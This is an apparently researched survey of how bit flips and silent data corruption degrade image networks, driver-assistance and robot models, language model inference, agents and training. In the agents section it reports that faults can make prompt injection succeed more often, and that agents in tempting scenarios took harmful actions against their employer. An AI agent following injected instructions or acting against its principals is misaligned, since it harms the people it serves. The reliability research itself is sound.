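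A group's size also matters. In LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, the first convolutional layer had the highest factor, which Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues (2025) put at upwards of 2.5 percent in *ML Accelerator Reliability*. But that layer has only 150 of the network's 44,190 weights. If a flip is equally likely to hit any weight, about one in 295 lands in this layer, and the layer adds only about one wrong answer per 12,000 flips across the network. Protecting such a small layer takes few resources, though, so it can still be the right place to start.

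The high factor of LeNet's first layer seems to contradict the 2017 study, in which the fully connected layers at the end were the most sensitive. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) found the same reversal in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, where they held single bits of weights at 0 or 1 in a similar digit reader. Harmful faults were about 50 percent more common in its convolutional layers than in its fully connected ones. The researchers suggest that damage to the early layers spoils all the visual features the network extracts.

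Which layer is most vulnerable depends on whether the fault hits a calculation or a stored weight. In the main experiments of Li and colleagues, a flip in an arithmetic unit affected one sum, wherever it happened. A wrong stored weight affects every position in a feature map in a convolutional layer, but only one output in a fully connected layer.

Meta also measured the factor on three of the recommendation models it uses in production. Jiao and colleagues report that, for some weights, flipping the top exponent bit almost always gave a wrong output. On average across the models' dense layers, flipping that bit gave a wrong output more than 20 percent of the time. Meta used such measurements to decide how to handle errors in its AI chip, MTIA.

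### Vision transformers

The networks in the 2017 study were all convolutional. Many newer image networks are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, a step called patch embedding. The lists then pass through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention step mixes information between patches, and a small fully connected network processes each patch separately. Both steps add their results to each patch's list instead of replacing it, which is called a residual connection.

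Most flips also do no harm in vision transformers. *ALBERTA* (2023) puts the chance that a transient error changes the label at 0.98 percent for DeiT-base and 2.49 percent for the smaller DeiT-tiny. Errors in several layers never changed a label, and the final layer was the most vulnerable, as in AlexNet. Each error is less likely to change the larger model's label, but that model performs 13.9 times as many operations. If every operation has the same chance of an error, errors will cause the larger model to mislabel about 5.5 times as many pictures.

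Flips in weights give a similar rate. *SENTRY* (Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues, 2026) injected about 51,000 flips into two small vision transformers with 32-bit weights. About 3 percent of the flips caused a failure, meaning a marked loss of accuracy or the appearance of NaN or infinity. In the larger model, more than 92 percent of the failures were catastrophic. The 3 percent rate is close to one in 32, as expected if the top exponent bit caused nearly all the failures.

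Bhaduri and colleagues also identify the normalization layers as weak points, whereas normalization protected AlexNet. Their sampling may partly explain this. They first picked one of the model's weight arrays at random, then a number within it, so a normalization layer with a few hundred weights received as many flips as a matrix with tens of thousands. The 3 percent is therefore not the failure rate for a random flip in memory.

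The mathematics of normalization also gives a reason to expect less protection. Normalization in a transformer subtracts the average of a patch's list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If one of the $n$ numbers is enormous compared with the rest, it becomes about $\sqrt{n-1}$, and all the others become about $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$. In the smaller of the two models, $n$ is 192, so the results are about 13.8 and −0.07. The error is no longer huge, but the other 191 numbers are now almost identical, so nearly all the block's information about that patch is lost.

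Residual connections can help or hurt. Bhaduri and colleagues warn that they carry a wrong value forward without weakening it. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, argue that they smooth errors out, because each step adds to data that the chip has already computed correctly. The disagreement may come from number formats. Coelho and colleagues tested a chip that computes with 8-bit integers, where a wrong value is at most moderately large, so the correct part of the sum still affects the result. In a 32-bit float, a wrong value can reach 10³⁸, which makes the correct part negligible.

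Coelho and colleagues exposed a small Google accelerator chip to a neutron beam for more than 266 hours. Most silent errors changed the network's confidence scores without changing the label. Even when the label changed, the correct one stayed among the five with the highest scores. The exception was patch embedding, where 15 to 20 percent of silent errors led to a wrong label. This step compresses the picture, every later block depends on it, and it has no residual connection. A model that used overlapping convolutions here had a lower error rate, possibly because neighbouring patches then share some information.

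*Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* (2025) also found the beginning of the network sensitive, with the first block standing out in every model. The researchers flipped a fixed share of the weight bits in one 8-bit layer at a time, so the results show the combined effect of many flips. Bypassing one block at a time reduced accuracy in a similar pattern, which suggests that a block is vulnerable largely because the network relies on it.

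### From a wrong number to a collision

Small errors in a classifier's scores usually don't matter, because only the top label counts. Networks that steer a car or a robot may output distances, speeds or positions directly, in which case every error in the last layer reaches the controls. Most of these errors are too small to matter, and a new camera frame soon replaces a wrong activation, but a wrong weight remains and affects every frame.

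In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a simulator where the car responded to the network's output. They flipped two bits per run, which ECC can't correct. When they chose the weights at random, no run ended in a collision. When they searched for the most harmful bits and flipped them at a dangerous moment, 24.5 percent of runs ended in a forward collision and 61 percent in a side collision. Timing mattered much less than the choice of bits. When they flipped the same bits at random moments, the rates were 21.5 and 59 percent.

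The comparison makes random flips look safer than they are. In the random runs, Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits, while their search could also choose exponent bits. Flipping the sign of a single weight rarely does much harm. A fair test would have flipped any of the 32 bits, and at the 3 percent rate seen in vision transformers, some of those runs might well have gone wrong.

Robot models show a similar gap between random and chosen flips, even with integer weights. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Hundreds of random flips in the 8-bit weights did no harm. In models that output the movement directly, one to five chosen flips made the robot fail every task. Models that build up the movement gradually from random noise took about 100 to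 300 chosen flips.

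## How a wrong value changes the text of a language model

Unlike an image network, which computes its answer in a single forward pass, a language model runs a pass for every token it writes, and each pass builds on the results of earlier ones. A bit flip may therefore change nothing, one token, or everything the model writes from that point on.

### From the prompt to the last token

The model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. In each transformer block, the attention step computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant context and the values to draw information from it. It stores the keys and values in memory, in the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

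At the end of the prompt, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and picks the first token of the answer. In the decode stage that follows, the model takes that token as its next input, combines it with the cached context, picks another token and adds new keys and values to the cache. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

Suppose a model is adding 7 and 5 and has written "7". The next token should be "+", which has a score of 12, while "−" has a score of 9. If a fault raises the score of "−" to 11, the model still writes "+". If the fault raises it to 13, the model writes "−", and the next pass starts from "7 −". Even if the hardware works perfectly from then on, the answer will probably be 2. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case, in which a plus sign became a minus sign in the second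 step of a calculation and the final answer was wrong.

A one-off calculation error that leaves the current token unchanged can still affect later tokens, but the effect usually fades. The wrong activation alters the keys and values that later blocks compute for the same token, and these stay in the cache, but they are one token's entries among hundreds or thousands. Huang and colleagues are therefore nearly right that such an error spreads no further.

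### One flip per trial

Huang and colleagues measured how the damage depends on the stage. Their three main models were Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini with 3.8 billion weights, a DeepSeek chat model with 6.9 billion, and Google's Gemma with 8.5 billion. Nine of the 13 tests were multiple choice, and the other four required written solutions to mathematics or programming problems.

In each trial, the researchers flipped one random bit of a half-precision number, either an activation just after the model computed it, to imitate a calculation fault, or a stored weight, to imitate a memory fault. They processed the last prompt token separately, as the first-token stage, to distinguish damage to the cache from damage to the first token. They ran ten trials per question for each combination of fault type and stage. The model always picked the highest-scoring token, so its word choice was not random.

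The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for four of the tests, averaged over the three models:

| Test | Fault-free accuracy | Prefill, activation | Prefill, weight | First token, activation | First token, weight | Decode, activation | Decode, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 83.71% | 0.90 | 1.66 | 4.24 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ARC (school science, multiple choice) | 76.31% | 0.58 | 1.38 | 2.90 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
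| GSM8K (school mathematics, written) | 61.22% | 0.83 | 1.93 | 1.25 | 2.20 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| HumanEval (programming, written) | 42.43% | 2.25 | 4.20 | 3.95 | 5.00 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The losses of 4.24 and 5.00 points are the largest averages for multiple choice and for written answers.

In a multiple-choice test, the first token is the answer, so a bit flip in the later decode stage can't change it. A flipped activation in the first-token stage does the most harm because it feeds directly into that token. A flipped weight does much less harm there. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model processing only one token at this stage, but that can't be the whole reason, since a flipped activation also affects only one token. The size of the numbers probably matters too. Flipping the top exponent bit turns an activation of 0.5 into 32,768, but a weight of 0.02 into only about 1,300.

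For written answers, a flipped weight did more harm than a flipped activation at every stage. The activation is wrong in one pass, while the weight stays wrong in every later pass.

Huang and colleagues may have underestimated the losses for the decode stage. They chose the moment of the flip at random, and the programming test allows up to 512 tokens, so when the program was short, the flip could occur after the part of the output that mattered. But Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, also found prefill more sensitive than decoding. They attribute this to the cache, which the model fills mostly during prefill. Errors at that stage reach every later token, whereas a token computed wrongly during decoding still draws on a mostly correct cache.

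### Where in the network a flip does most harm

Huang and colleagues also flipped activations in one transformer block at a time during the first-token stage. On ARC, Phi's accuracy was 81.26 to 82.21 percent for flips in the first 29 of its 32 blocks and 80.16 to 80.39 percent for flips in the last three. The other models also did worse for flips in the last three or four blocks. The difference is only one or two points. Errors in earlier blocks pass through many more steps that can shrink them, such as normalization, while errors near the end go almost directly into the token scores.

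Chai and colleagues found that the final layer, which computes the token scores, was the most vulnerable part of each of their six models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, more than 18 percent of the errors that reached this layer's output changed the text, compared with roughly 3 to 6 percent for attention and the fully connected layers.

Within the last block, the most sensitive part was the down-projection layer. Each block contains a fully connected part that expands a token's list of numbers (from 3,072 to 16,384 in Phi) and then uses the down-projection to compress it again. Flips in the down-projection's output lowered accuracy on BoolQ by 7 points in Phi and by 10 in both DeepSeek and Gemma, while flips in the expanding layer's output did the least harm.

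Huang and colleagues conclude that expansion dilutes an error and compression concentrates it. That makes sense for errors that enter a layer, but in these trials the researchers flipped bits in the layer's output, after the compression. *ReaLM* offers an explanation that fits better. The two layers it found most sensitive in Llama 2 were the down-projection and the output projection of the attention step. Both pass their results to a normalization step, where one enormous number can make the others negligible, as in vision transformers. The output projection doesn't shorten the list of numbers, so compression can't explain its sensitivity.

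Researchers disagree about how vulnerable the early blocks are. Xie and colleagues found them more vulnerable than later ones, and Chai and colleagues measured an error rate of nearly 30 percent in the first block of a Llama model with three billion weights. The timing of the flips may explain part of the disagreement. Xie and colleagues injected errors during prefill, when a wrong value in the first block can corrupt the keys and values that all later blocks store. Huang and colleagues injected them only after the cache for the rest of the prompt was complete and correct.

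### Critical tokens

A fault affects the answer far more at some tokens than at others. Huang and colleagues took one problem from GSM8K and injected 100 faults at every fourth decoding step from step 4 to step 64. At most steps, nearly all the answers stayed correct, but at two steps accuracy fell by up to 10 points. They found the same pattern in other problems. They suspect that the critical tokens are those the reasoning depends on, such as a number in a calculation, rather than words such as "the".

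Errors in early steps were also harder to recover from than errors in late ones, presumably because the first tokens of an answer set up the approach and later tokens fill in details.

A model that always picks the highest-scoring token can't undo a bad choice. Beam search instead keeps several candidate texts and drops those with lower overall probability. Sun and colleagues tested it on translation and summarization with calculation faults. It made the output more resilient in the two models trained specially for these tasks, but the differences in the general-purpose models were too small to be conclusive.

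### Why a flipped weight does lasting harm

Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults into several language models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Falcon3. They flipped one or two bits of an activation, or two bits of a weight, because error-correcting memory would repair a single flipped bit in a weight. Scores fell by an average of 2.28 percent relative to the original score, so a drop from 80 to 78 points would count as 2.5 percent. The largest loss, 13.09 percent, came from flipping bits in the weights of Qwen2.5 and testing it on the GSM8K problems.

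Both studies found that bit flips harmed written answers more than multiple-choice answers. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the average loss was 3.2 percent for written answers and 1.65 percent for multiple choice. Both studies also found that bit flips in weights did more harm than bit flips in activations when the model had to write a long answer, and both traced most of the harm to the top exponent bit.

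Sun and colleagues traced individual faults through the network to see why faults in weights matter more than faults in activations. During prefill, the model processes the prompt as a matrix with one row per token. A wrong weight corrupts one number in every row, and the next layer spreads the error to every number in the matrix. A bit flip in an activation affects only one row until the next attention step, and normalization may shrink the error before then.

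The type of fault also affects how often the damage is visible. In GSM8K runs with a flipped weight, 13.28 percent of the outputs were visibly distorted, for example by endlessly repeated tokens, compared with about 1 percent in runs with flipped activations. Most of the remaining wrong answers were fluent solutions containing a mistake that a reader would notice only by checking.

### Flips in the cache

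The cache takes up more memory as the text grows, so a bit flip is more likely to land in it. Huang and colleagues flipped bits in the cache and found it more robust than the weights. Accuracy on ARC fell by only 0.23 points in DeepSeek and 0.78 in Phi. But the effect depended heavily on which block's cache was corrupted. Phi scored 82.50 percent with flips in block 8 and 73.33 percent with flips in block 9. The researchers have no firm explanation for the gap.

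If only one conversation uses the cache, a flip there does no more harm once that conversation ends. But servers can reuse cached calculations for all users whose prompts begin with the same text, such as a company chatbot's hidden instructions. Yamamoto and Matsuura explain that vLLM, a widely used server program, puts new tokens into new blocks of memory and never rewrites a full block. A flip therefore stays until the server discards the block. Their follow-up study, *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), cites records from a large cloud provider in which such blocks remained in use for up to 20 hours.

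### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models split the fully connected part of each block into several networks, called experts. A small layer called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring few. A bit flip in one expert's weights can directly affect only the tokens sent to that expert.

Huang and colleagues compared Phi with a mixture-of-experts version of it. On ARC, flipping a weight during prefill lowered the ordinary model's score by 1.38 points and the mixture model's by 0.66. The two were about equally robust to flipped activations, because activations are always in a part of the network that is in use.

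This advantage is per flip. The mixture model has 41.9 billion weights, eleven times as many as the ordinary one, so random memory faults should occur in it about eleven times as often. With half the damage per flip, it would still lose about five times as many answers on ARC.

Sun and colleagues found a mixture-of-experts model more robust than an ordinary model on written answers but slightly less robust on multiple choice. In their model, each token goes to two of eight experts, so about a quarter of the prompt's tokens pass through a faulty expert. Attention then spreads the error to other tokens, and the error can change which experts the later routers choose. When the model writes a long answer, most of the later tokens go to experts without the fault and draw on cached context, so the error has less effect.

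The router is sensitive to bit flips. When Sun and colleagues flipped bits only in router weights during a translation test, 78.6 percent of the flips changed the choice of experts. Of those, 47.4 percent (about 37 percent of all the flips) changed at least one token in the translation. Translation quality fell by only about 2 percent, so many of the altered translations must still have been good. Random faults seldom hit a router, because routers hold less than 0.1 percent of the weights in the model that Huang and colleagues tested.

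### What average accuracy hides

Like an SDC probability, these losses apply only to runs in which a flip has occurred. They are also averages over many harmless flips and a few very harmful ones. When Huang and colleagues flipped random bits of activations during prefill, Phi's BoolQ score fell by 1.29 points. One random flip in 16 hits the top exponent bit, and the score fell by about 21 points when they flipped that bit every time. That bit alone would produce an average loss of 1.33 points, so most other flips must have had almost no effect.

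Accuracy also hides answers that change from wrong to right. Take a test with two possible answers, and suppose a fault reverses a share $f$ of the model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. If the fault-free accuracy is $a$, the loss is

$$f a - f(1-a) = f(2a-1)$$

On BoolQ, $a$ is 0.837, so a loss of 4.24 points means that about 6.3 percent of the answers changed. XCOPA, another of the 13 tests, asks the model to choose between two explanations or consequences in languages such as Haitian Creole. The models score only 55.7 percent on it, barely better than guessing. Their largest average loss was 1.35 points, but by the same formula about 11.8 percent of the answers would have changed. The loss would be zero at an accuracy of 50 percent, however many answers changed. Huang and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions from tests on which a model does badly.

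Sun and colleagues found that some models scored higher with calculation faults than without on one test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. Random damage is unlikely to make a model more truthful, so the faults probably prevented some of the models' usual mistakes.

In their follow-up, Yamamoto and Matsuura counted changed answers and wrong answers separately. They flipped the highest mantissa bit of one number in a shared part of the cache, at 30 random places, and put questions to a Qwen3 model with eight billion weights. The table covers only questions that the model answers correctly without a fault:

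| Test | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple choice with written reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Short trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

A program can change in many ways and still pass its tests, but a changed answer to a trivia question usually states a different fact. The 59 percent is somewhat too high, because the automatic scoring rejected answers such as "Tamar River" where it expected "Tamar". The researchers read the answers themselves and put the share at 47 percent.

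The bit flips mostly changed the text where two tokens had nearly equal probabilities, but the harm depended on how reliably the model answered correctly without them. Yamamoto and Matsuura ran the model 16 times on each question without bit flips, choosing tokens with some randomness. The model gave at least one wrong answer to only 11 percent of the trivia questions, and the bit flips did harm only on those questions. Users would therefore see the kind of mistakes the model already makes.

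Some answers also change on healthy hardware. On MMLU-Pro, grouping the requests into different batches made 1.5 percent of the correct answers wrong, compared with 3.8 percent for a bit flip. The difference is too small for anyone to identify the cause of a particular wrong answer.

### Reasoning models

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A fault can then corrupt more tokens, but the model also has a chance to correct itself.

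On the GSM8K problems, Sun and colleagues found that the chance to recover mattered more. Calculation faults during the written reasoning hardly ever changed the final answer, so the plus sign that became a minus sign was an exception. Faults did more harm when the researchers told the models to give only the final number. For calculation faults, this comparison is biased towards reasoning, because the flips in the reasoning runs struck only the reasoning, never the final answer. Flipped weights affected the answer in both cases, and reduced accuracy by roughly a tenth with reasoning and by more without it.

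In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave competition mathematics to three reasoning models and programming problems to other models. They flipped each bit of the weights with the same probability, which they varied from one in a trillion to one in 10,000. At low rates, most of the faulty answers were fluent but illogical, with contradictions or false derivations. As the rate rose, the mathematics models began to mix languages or stop early, and finally produced only meaningless tokens. The programming models went straight from faulty logic to meaningless tokens once the rate exceeded one in a billion.

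A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so a rate of one flip per billion bits means about 112 flips. At one per trillion, about nine runs in ten would have no flip. Some of the illogical answers at the lowest rates may therefore be mistakes the models would have made without any flips.

### Agents that act on the text

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a calendar or a bank's payment system. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the next prompt. A wrong token can therefore lead to a wrong action, though the agent may detect a failure and try again.

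In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models of 27 to 30 billion weights each. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one random weight and left them flipped until the run ended. They compared more than 4,300 faulty runs with more than 2,400 fault-free ones.

Some agents recovered from malformed commands. The tool rejected the command or nothing happened, and the agent could use the tool's description to correct it. The two Qwen models still completed the task in about a quarter of the runs with a malformed command, and IBM's Granite model did so in 3.3 percent. For one of the Qwen models, the reported rate of malformed commands was 61.4 percent. That is implausibly high for random flips in one weight out of 27 billion, so the model probably makes many such mistakes even without a bit flip.

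No agent recovered from what the researchers call a token storm, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its length limit. Token storms occurred in 1.3 to 11.3 percent of faulty runs, depending on the model. Faulty runs of the main Qwen model produced 38 percent more tokens on average, and runs with token storms accounted for 96 percent of the increase. By these figures, nearly all the extra computation occurred in runs that failed, although Rubey and colleagues describe it as computation needed for recovery.

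In the most worrying runs, the agent wrote fluent text and a valid command, but the command was wrong. It misread a number in one run, changed a payment for no reason in another, and reported a problem to the wrong person in a third. A tool can reject a command with the wrong format, but it can't detect that a well-formed payment is for the wrong amount.

Rubey and colleagues also tested whether faults make agents easier to manipulate through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. On average, faults made almost no difference. For the main Qwen model, attacks succeeded in 32.7 percent of fault-free runs and 32.5 percent of faulty ones. Here too, individual flips could have much larger effects than the average. The researchers took one fault that had let an attack through and reran the whole test with the same damaged weight. Attacks succeeded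 43 percent of the time, up from 31 percent, and in a simulated workplace chat the rate rose from 57 to 92 percent. The agent completed its ordinary tasks as well as before, so the damage would not have been noticeable in its normal work. Because the researchers picked this fault for its effect, the result shows that such flips exist but not how common they are.

In another test, agents faced situations that tempted them to act against their employer. The main Qwen model's rate of harmful actions rose from 33.3 to 42.2 percent with faults, while the rates for the other two models fell slightly. Rubey and colleagues say future work needs stricter statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation between runs.

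Some robots and game-playing agents use a language model to plan the task and a smaller network, the controller, to choose each movement. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, injected calculation errors into such a system, which plays the video game Minecraft. Both networks coped with up to about one flipped bit in ten million, but at higher rates the controller was much more robust than the planner. The researchers attribute the planner's weakness to a few very large activations combined with the normalization that follows them. The planner's mistakes can also last longer, because the controller picks a new movement at every step but can spend 600 steps on a wrong subtask before the system asks for a new plan.

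## What silent corruption does to training

When a brief fault makes a finished network mislabel a picture, the network still processes the next picture with the correct weights. In training, the calculation produces the weights, so an error can stay in the model long after the fault has ended. But later training steps can also repair the damage, because each one adjusts the weights again using new examples.

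### How a wrong gradient changes the weights

The backward pass computes a gradient for every weight, which shows how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. A routine called the optimizer then moves each weight in the direction opposite to its gradient. In the simplest scheme, it subtracts the gradient times a small number called the learning rate. With a weight of 0.5, a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0.498. If the gradient is stored in bfloat16 and its top exponent bit flips, the gradient becomes about 6.8 × 10³⁷ and the new weight about −6.8 × 10³⁵.

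Two standard techniques limit such jumps. Gradient clipping computes the gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared gradients. If the norm exceeds a limit, usually 1, clipping scales all the gradients down together. The other technique is the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

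The Adam optimizer keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by the learning rate times $m/\sqrt{v}$. Suppose $\beta_1$ is 0.9, $\beta_2$ is 0.999 and one wrong gradient $G$ is far larger than all earlier ones. Then $m$ is about 0.1$G$ and $\sqrt{v}$ about 0.032$G$, so the weight moves by about 3.2 learning rates, however large $G$ is. The error remains in $m$ and keeps moving the weight in the same direction over the following steps, for a total of about 32 learning rates including the first step. The error lasts much longer in $v$. If $G$ is 1,000 times the usual gradient, $\sqrt{v}$ rises to about 32 times its usual value and takes some 1,400 steps to halve. During those steps, the weight hardly responds to correct gradients.

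Altenbernd and colleagues found that clipping can itself cause trouble when the gradient norm becomes infinite. The scaling factor is then the limit divided by infinity, which is zero, so clipping sets every gradient to zero and the optimizer moves the weights using only the old averages in $m$. The norm can become infinite even when each gradient is finite, because squaring a number above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ exceeds the range of a 32-bit float. Without clipping, the outcome was worse because one corrupted gradient made $v$ infinite, which shrank the updates to zero and permanently stalled training.

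### How the error spreads between machines

Large training jobs use data parallelism, in which many copies of the model, called replicas, process different examples at the same time. The replicas then average their gradients and all apply the result. With 16 replicas, an error of 1.6 in one replica's gradient shifts the average by 0.1. An error of 10³⁰ is still enormous after division by 16 or by 10,000, and clipping the average then shrinks the correct gradients from the other replicas to almost nothing.

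The replicas stay identical after such a step because they all received the same wrong average, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a check of this kind. While training two language models, the developers regularly computed a hash, a short fingerprint, of each replica's weights and compared the results. The check catches a GPU that makes an error while updating its own copy, and it also exposed bugs in the training software. But it misses errors that occur before the averaging, a limit that Altenbernd and colleagues point out in a similar scheme.

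Having many healthy machines doesn't always dilute the error enough to prevent visible disruption. Lei and colleagues describe a ByteDance training job on around 10,000 GPUs in which silent corruption caused clear spikes in the gradient norm and the loss. When engineers removed the faulty GPU and reran the same stretch of training, the spikes did not appear.

### Training on defective machines

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines, or nodes, each with several accelerators, that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests because of silent corruption. Some had passed the tests at first and began to fail only after use in training. The researchers ran the same training on each defective node and on a healthy one. Their compiler fixed the order of all operations, so healthy nodes produced identical results down to the last bit, and any difference had to come from the defective hardware.

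In one experiment, researchers corrected each defective node's results after every attention and fully connected block so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 nodes produced errors. On Node 11, 2.9 percent of attention outputs were wrong, while Node 15 produced fewer than one error per 100 trillion values. On several nodes, errors came in bursts separated by long error-free periods.

Next, the researchers let errors build up within each training step but restored the correct weights afterward. They divided the norm of the gradient error by the norm of the correct gradient. The largest ratio on any node was 5.1 percent, and on eight nodes it never reached 1 percent. Some individual values on Node 9 had been wrong by a factor of trillions, but such errors can be small in absolute terms when the correct value is almost zero. For example, a gradient value that should be 10⁻¹⁵ but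 comes out as 0.01 is ten trillion times too large, yet adds little to the total error.

The first experiment probably understates how often these nodes fail, because its frequent corrections leave the accelerators idle more of the time and these defects show up less under a lighter load. Node 14 rarely made errors in that experiment, but it made them at every step in the gradient experiment.

In the third experiment, the researchers left errors uncorrected and pretrained a model with eight billion weights for 2,500 steps. The loss curves of all 15 defective nodes looked identical to the healthy node's, but the weights drifted further and further from the healthy model's. On Node 13, the weights matched exactly until about step 450 and then began to drift quickly. Most nodes drifted at similar rates even though some made errors far more often than others. The researchers conclude that an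 error only shifts training onto a slightly different path, and that the weights then keep drifting because training is sensitive to small changes.

Different weights don't necessarily make a model worse, so Ma and colleagues tested for harm by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, an existing language model, on six multiple-choice tests. As a control, they repeated the fine-tuning on a healthy node with a different random seed, which changed the order of the training examples. The table compares the answers with those of the original healthy run. It leaves out two failed runs on Node 6.

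| Test | Healthy accuracy | Accuracy on defective nodes | Answers changed by a new seed | Most answers changed by a defective node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.79% | 89.74–90.79% | 6.70% | 6.23% |
| MathQA | 37.22% | 34.47–38.63% | 56.75% | 42.24% |
| ScienceQA | 84.17% | 84.17–88.31% | 14.57% | 21.49% |
| OpenbookQA | 83.80% | 83.40–87.10% | 18.70% | 17.40% |
| BoolQ | 90.06% | 89.94–90.80% | 5.26% | 4.10% |
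| RACE | 87.47% | 87.11–88.12% | 9.95% | 6.95% |

In five tests, no defective node in the table changed more answers than the new seed did. On ScienceQA, six nodes changed more answers than the seed, an exception missing from the paper's discussion. None of the six scored below the healthy node, so the changes did no visible harm. A single alternative seed is also a rough measure of normal variation.

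On Node 6, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on CosmosQA, and the finished model scored zero. Guessing among four options would score about 25 percent, so the model had presumably stopped writing valid answers. Nodes 4 and 7 also had loss spikes on CosmosQA, but earlier, and training recovered. Node 6 also scored zero on RACE, but its scores on the other four tests were normal. In total, two of the 90 fine-tuning runs produced unusable models.

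### Why unstable training suffers more

Three of the same researchers followed this up on 12 defective nodes in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*. They varied the learning rate and Adam's $\beta_2$, and compared the final loss with that of a healthy node after 5,000 steps:

| Learning rate | $\beta_2$ | Largest loss increase | Nodes clearly worse |
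|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.17% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.32% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | training diverged on one node | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 0.27% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 3.08% | 6 |

The settings that suffered most from silent corruption were also less stable on healthy hardware. Adam's arithmetic may contribute, because an extreme gradient moves a weight by a total of about 6 times the learning rate when $\beta_2$ is 0.95 and about 32 times when it is 0.999. Developers can't simply avoid the risky settings, because one of them, a learning rate of 0.005, gave the lowest loss on the healthy node.

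The timing of the corruption also mattered. When training on the defective nodes began from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, the final loss was at most 0.05 percent higher at the same learning rate. By then, training had passed the warm-up phase, in which the learning rate gradually rises and small disturbances do more damage.

A larger model could also expose a hidden defect. Node 10 made no errors with the standard model but produced NaN with one whose layers were more than twice as wide. The wider model may have used the faulty circuits more heavily.

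### Faults in the forward and backward passes

Researchers can't choose where errors occur on a defective machine, so Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults while training a small Llama-style model with 60 million weights on one healthy GPU. They targeted one matrix-multiplication routine at a time, out of five in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass, and injected faults in about one training step in ten.

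The final weights differed in every run, but the loss rose almost only when the faults struck the backward pass. Faults in the forward pass sometimes caused a loss spike that disappeared immediately. Only faults in the backward pass made the gradient norm jump, from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity. A wrong activation affects the gradients for one batch before the computer discards it, whereas a wrong gradient can change the weights directly.

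The damage also depended on how often the fault recurred. With a fault in one backward routine at every step, the loss after 1,000 steps was 7.38, compared with 4.30 without faults. When the fault occurred in one step in ten, the loss was 4.77. At one step in a hundred it was 4.33, and at one in a thousand it was 4.30, the same as without faults.

Xia and colleagues found that some faults in the forward pass do lasting harm but have little visible effect at first. They corrupted the output of one component at a time in two models with fewer than 140 million weights. Errors in the values that attention passes on, or in the fully connected part, caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded. Errors in the keys, or in the queries that attention compares with them, hardly moved the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end. This is probably because attention converts the comparisons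 into shares that add up to 1, so a wrong key can't produce a huge output but can make the model draw on the wrong words and learn from them.

### 7,664 runs with simulated defects

For *LLM-PRISM*, researchers from Nvidia and two universities simulated stuck circuits in the design of Nvidia's H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 error patterns. They kept the patterns that the chip's protection would miss and replayed them while training two versions of GPT-2, an older language model, with 124 and 355 million weights. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which they treated as defective. The defect corrupted from one in a thousand eligible steps to all of them.

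Between 57 and 76 percent of the runs, depending on the number format and the model, ended with a perplexity within 1 percent of the fault-free value, the range in which healthy runs also vary. For the smaller model, the outcomes were:

| Format | Unharmed | Changed perplexity | No usable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| half precision | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit float | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

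These shares depend on the mix of error rates the researchers chose, so they don't give the odds for a randomly picked defective GPU. Perplexity stayed normal when the defect affected at most one training step in a hundred. Damage appeared when it affected at least one step in twenty, and the severity varied widely between runs. In half precision with errors at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but 5 percent of completed runs ended above 192.

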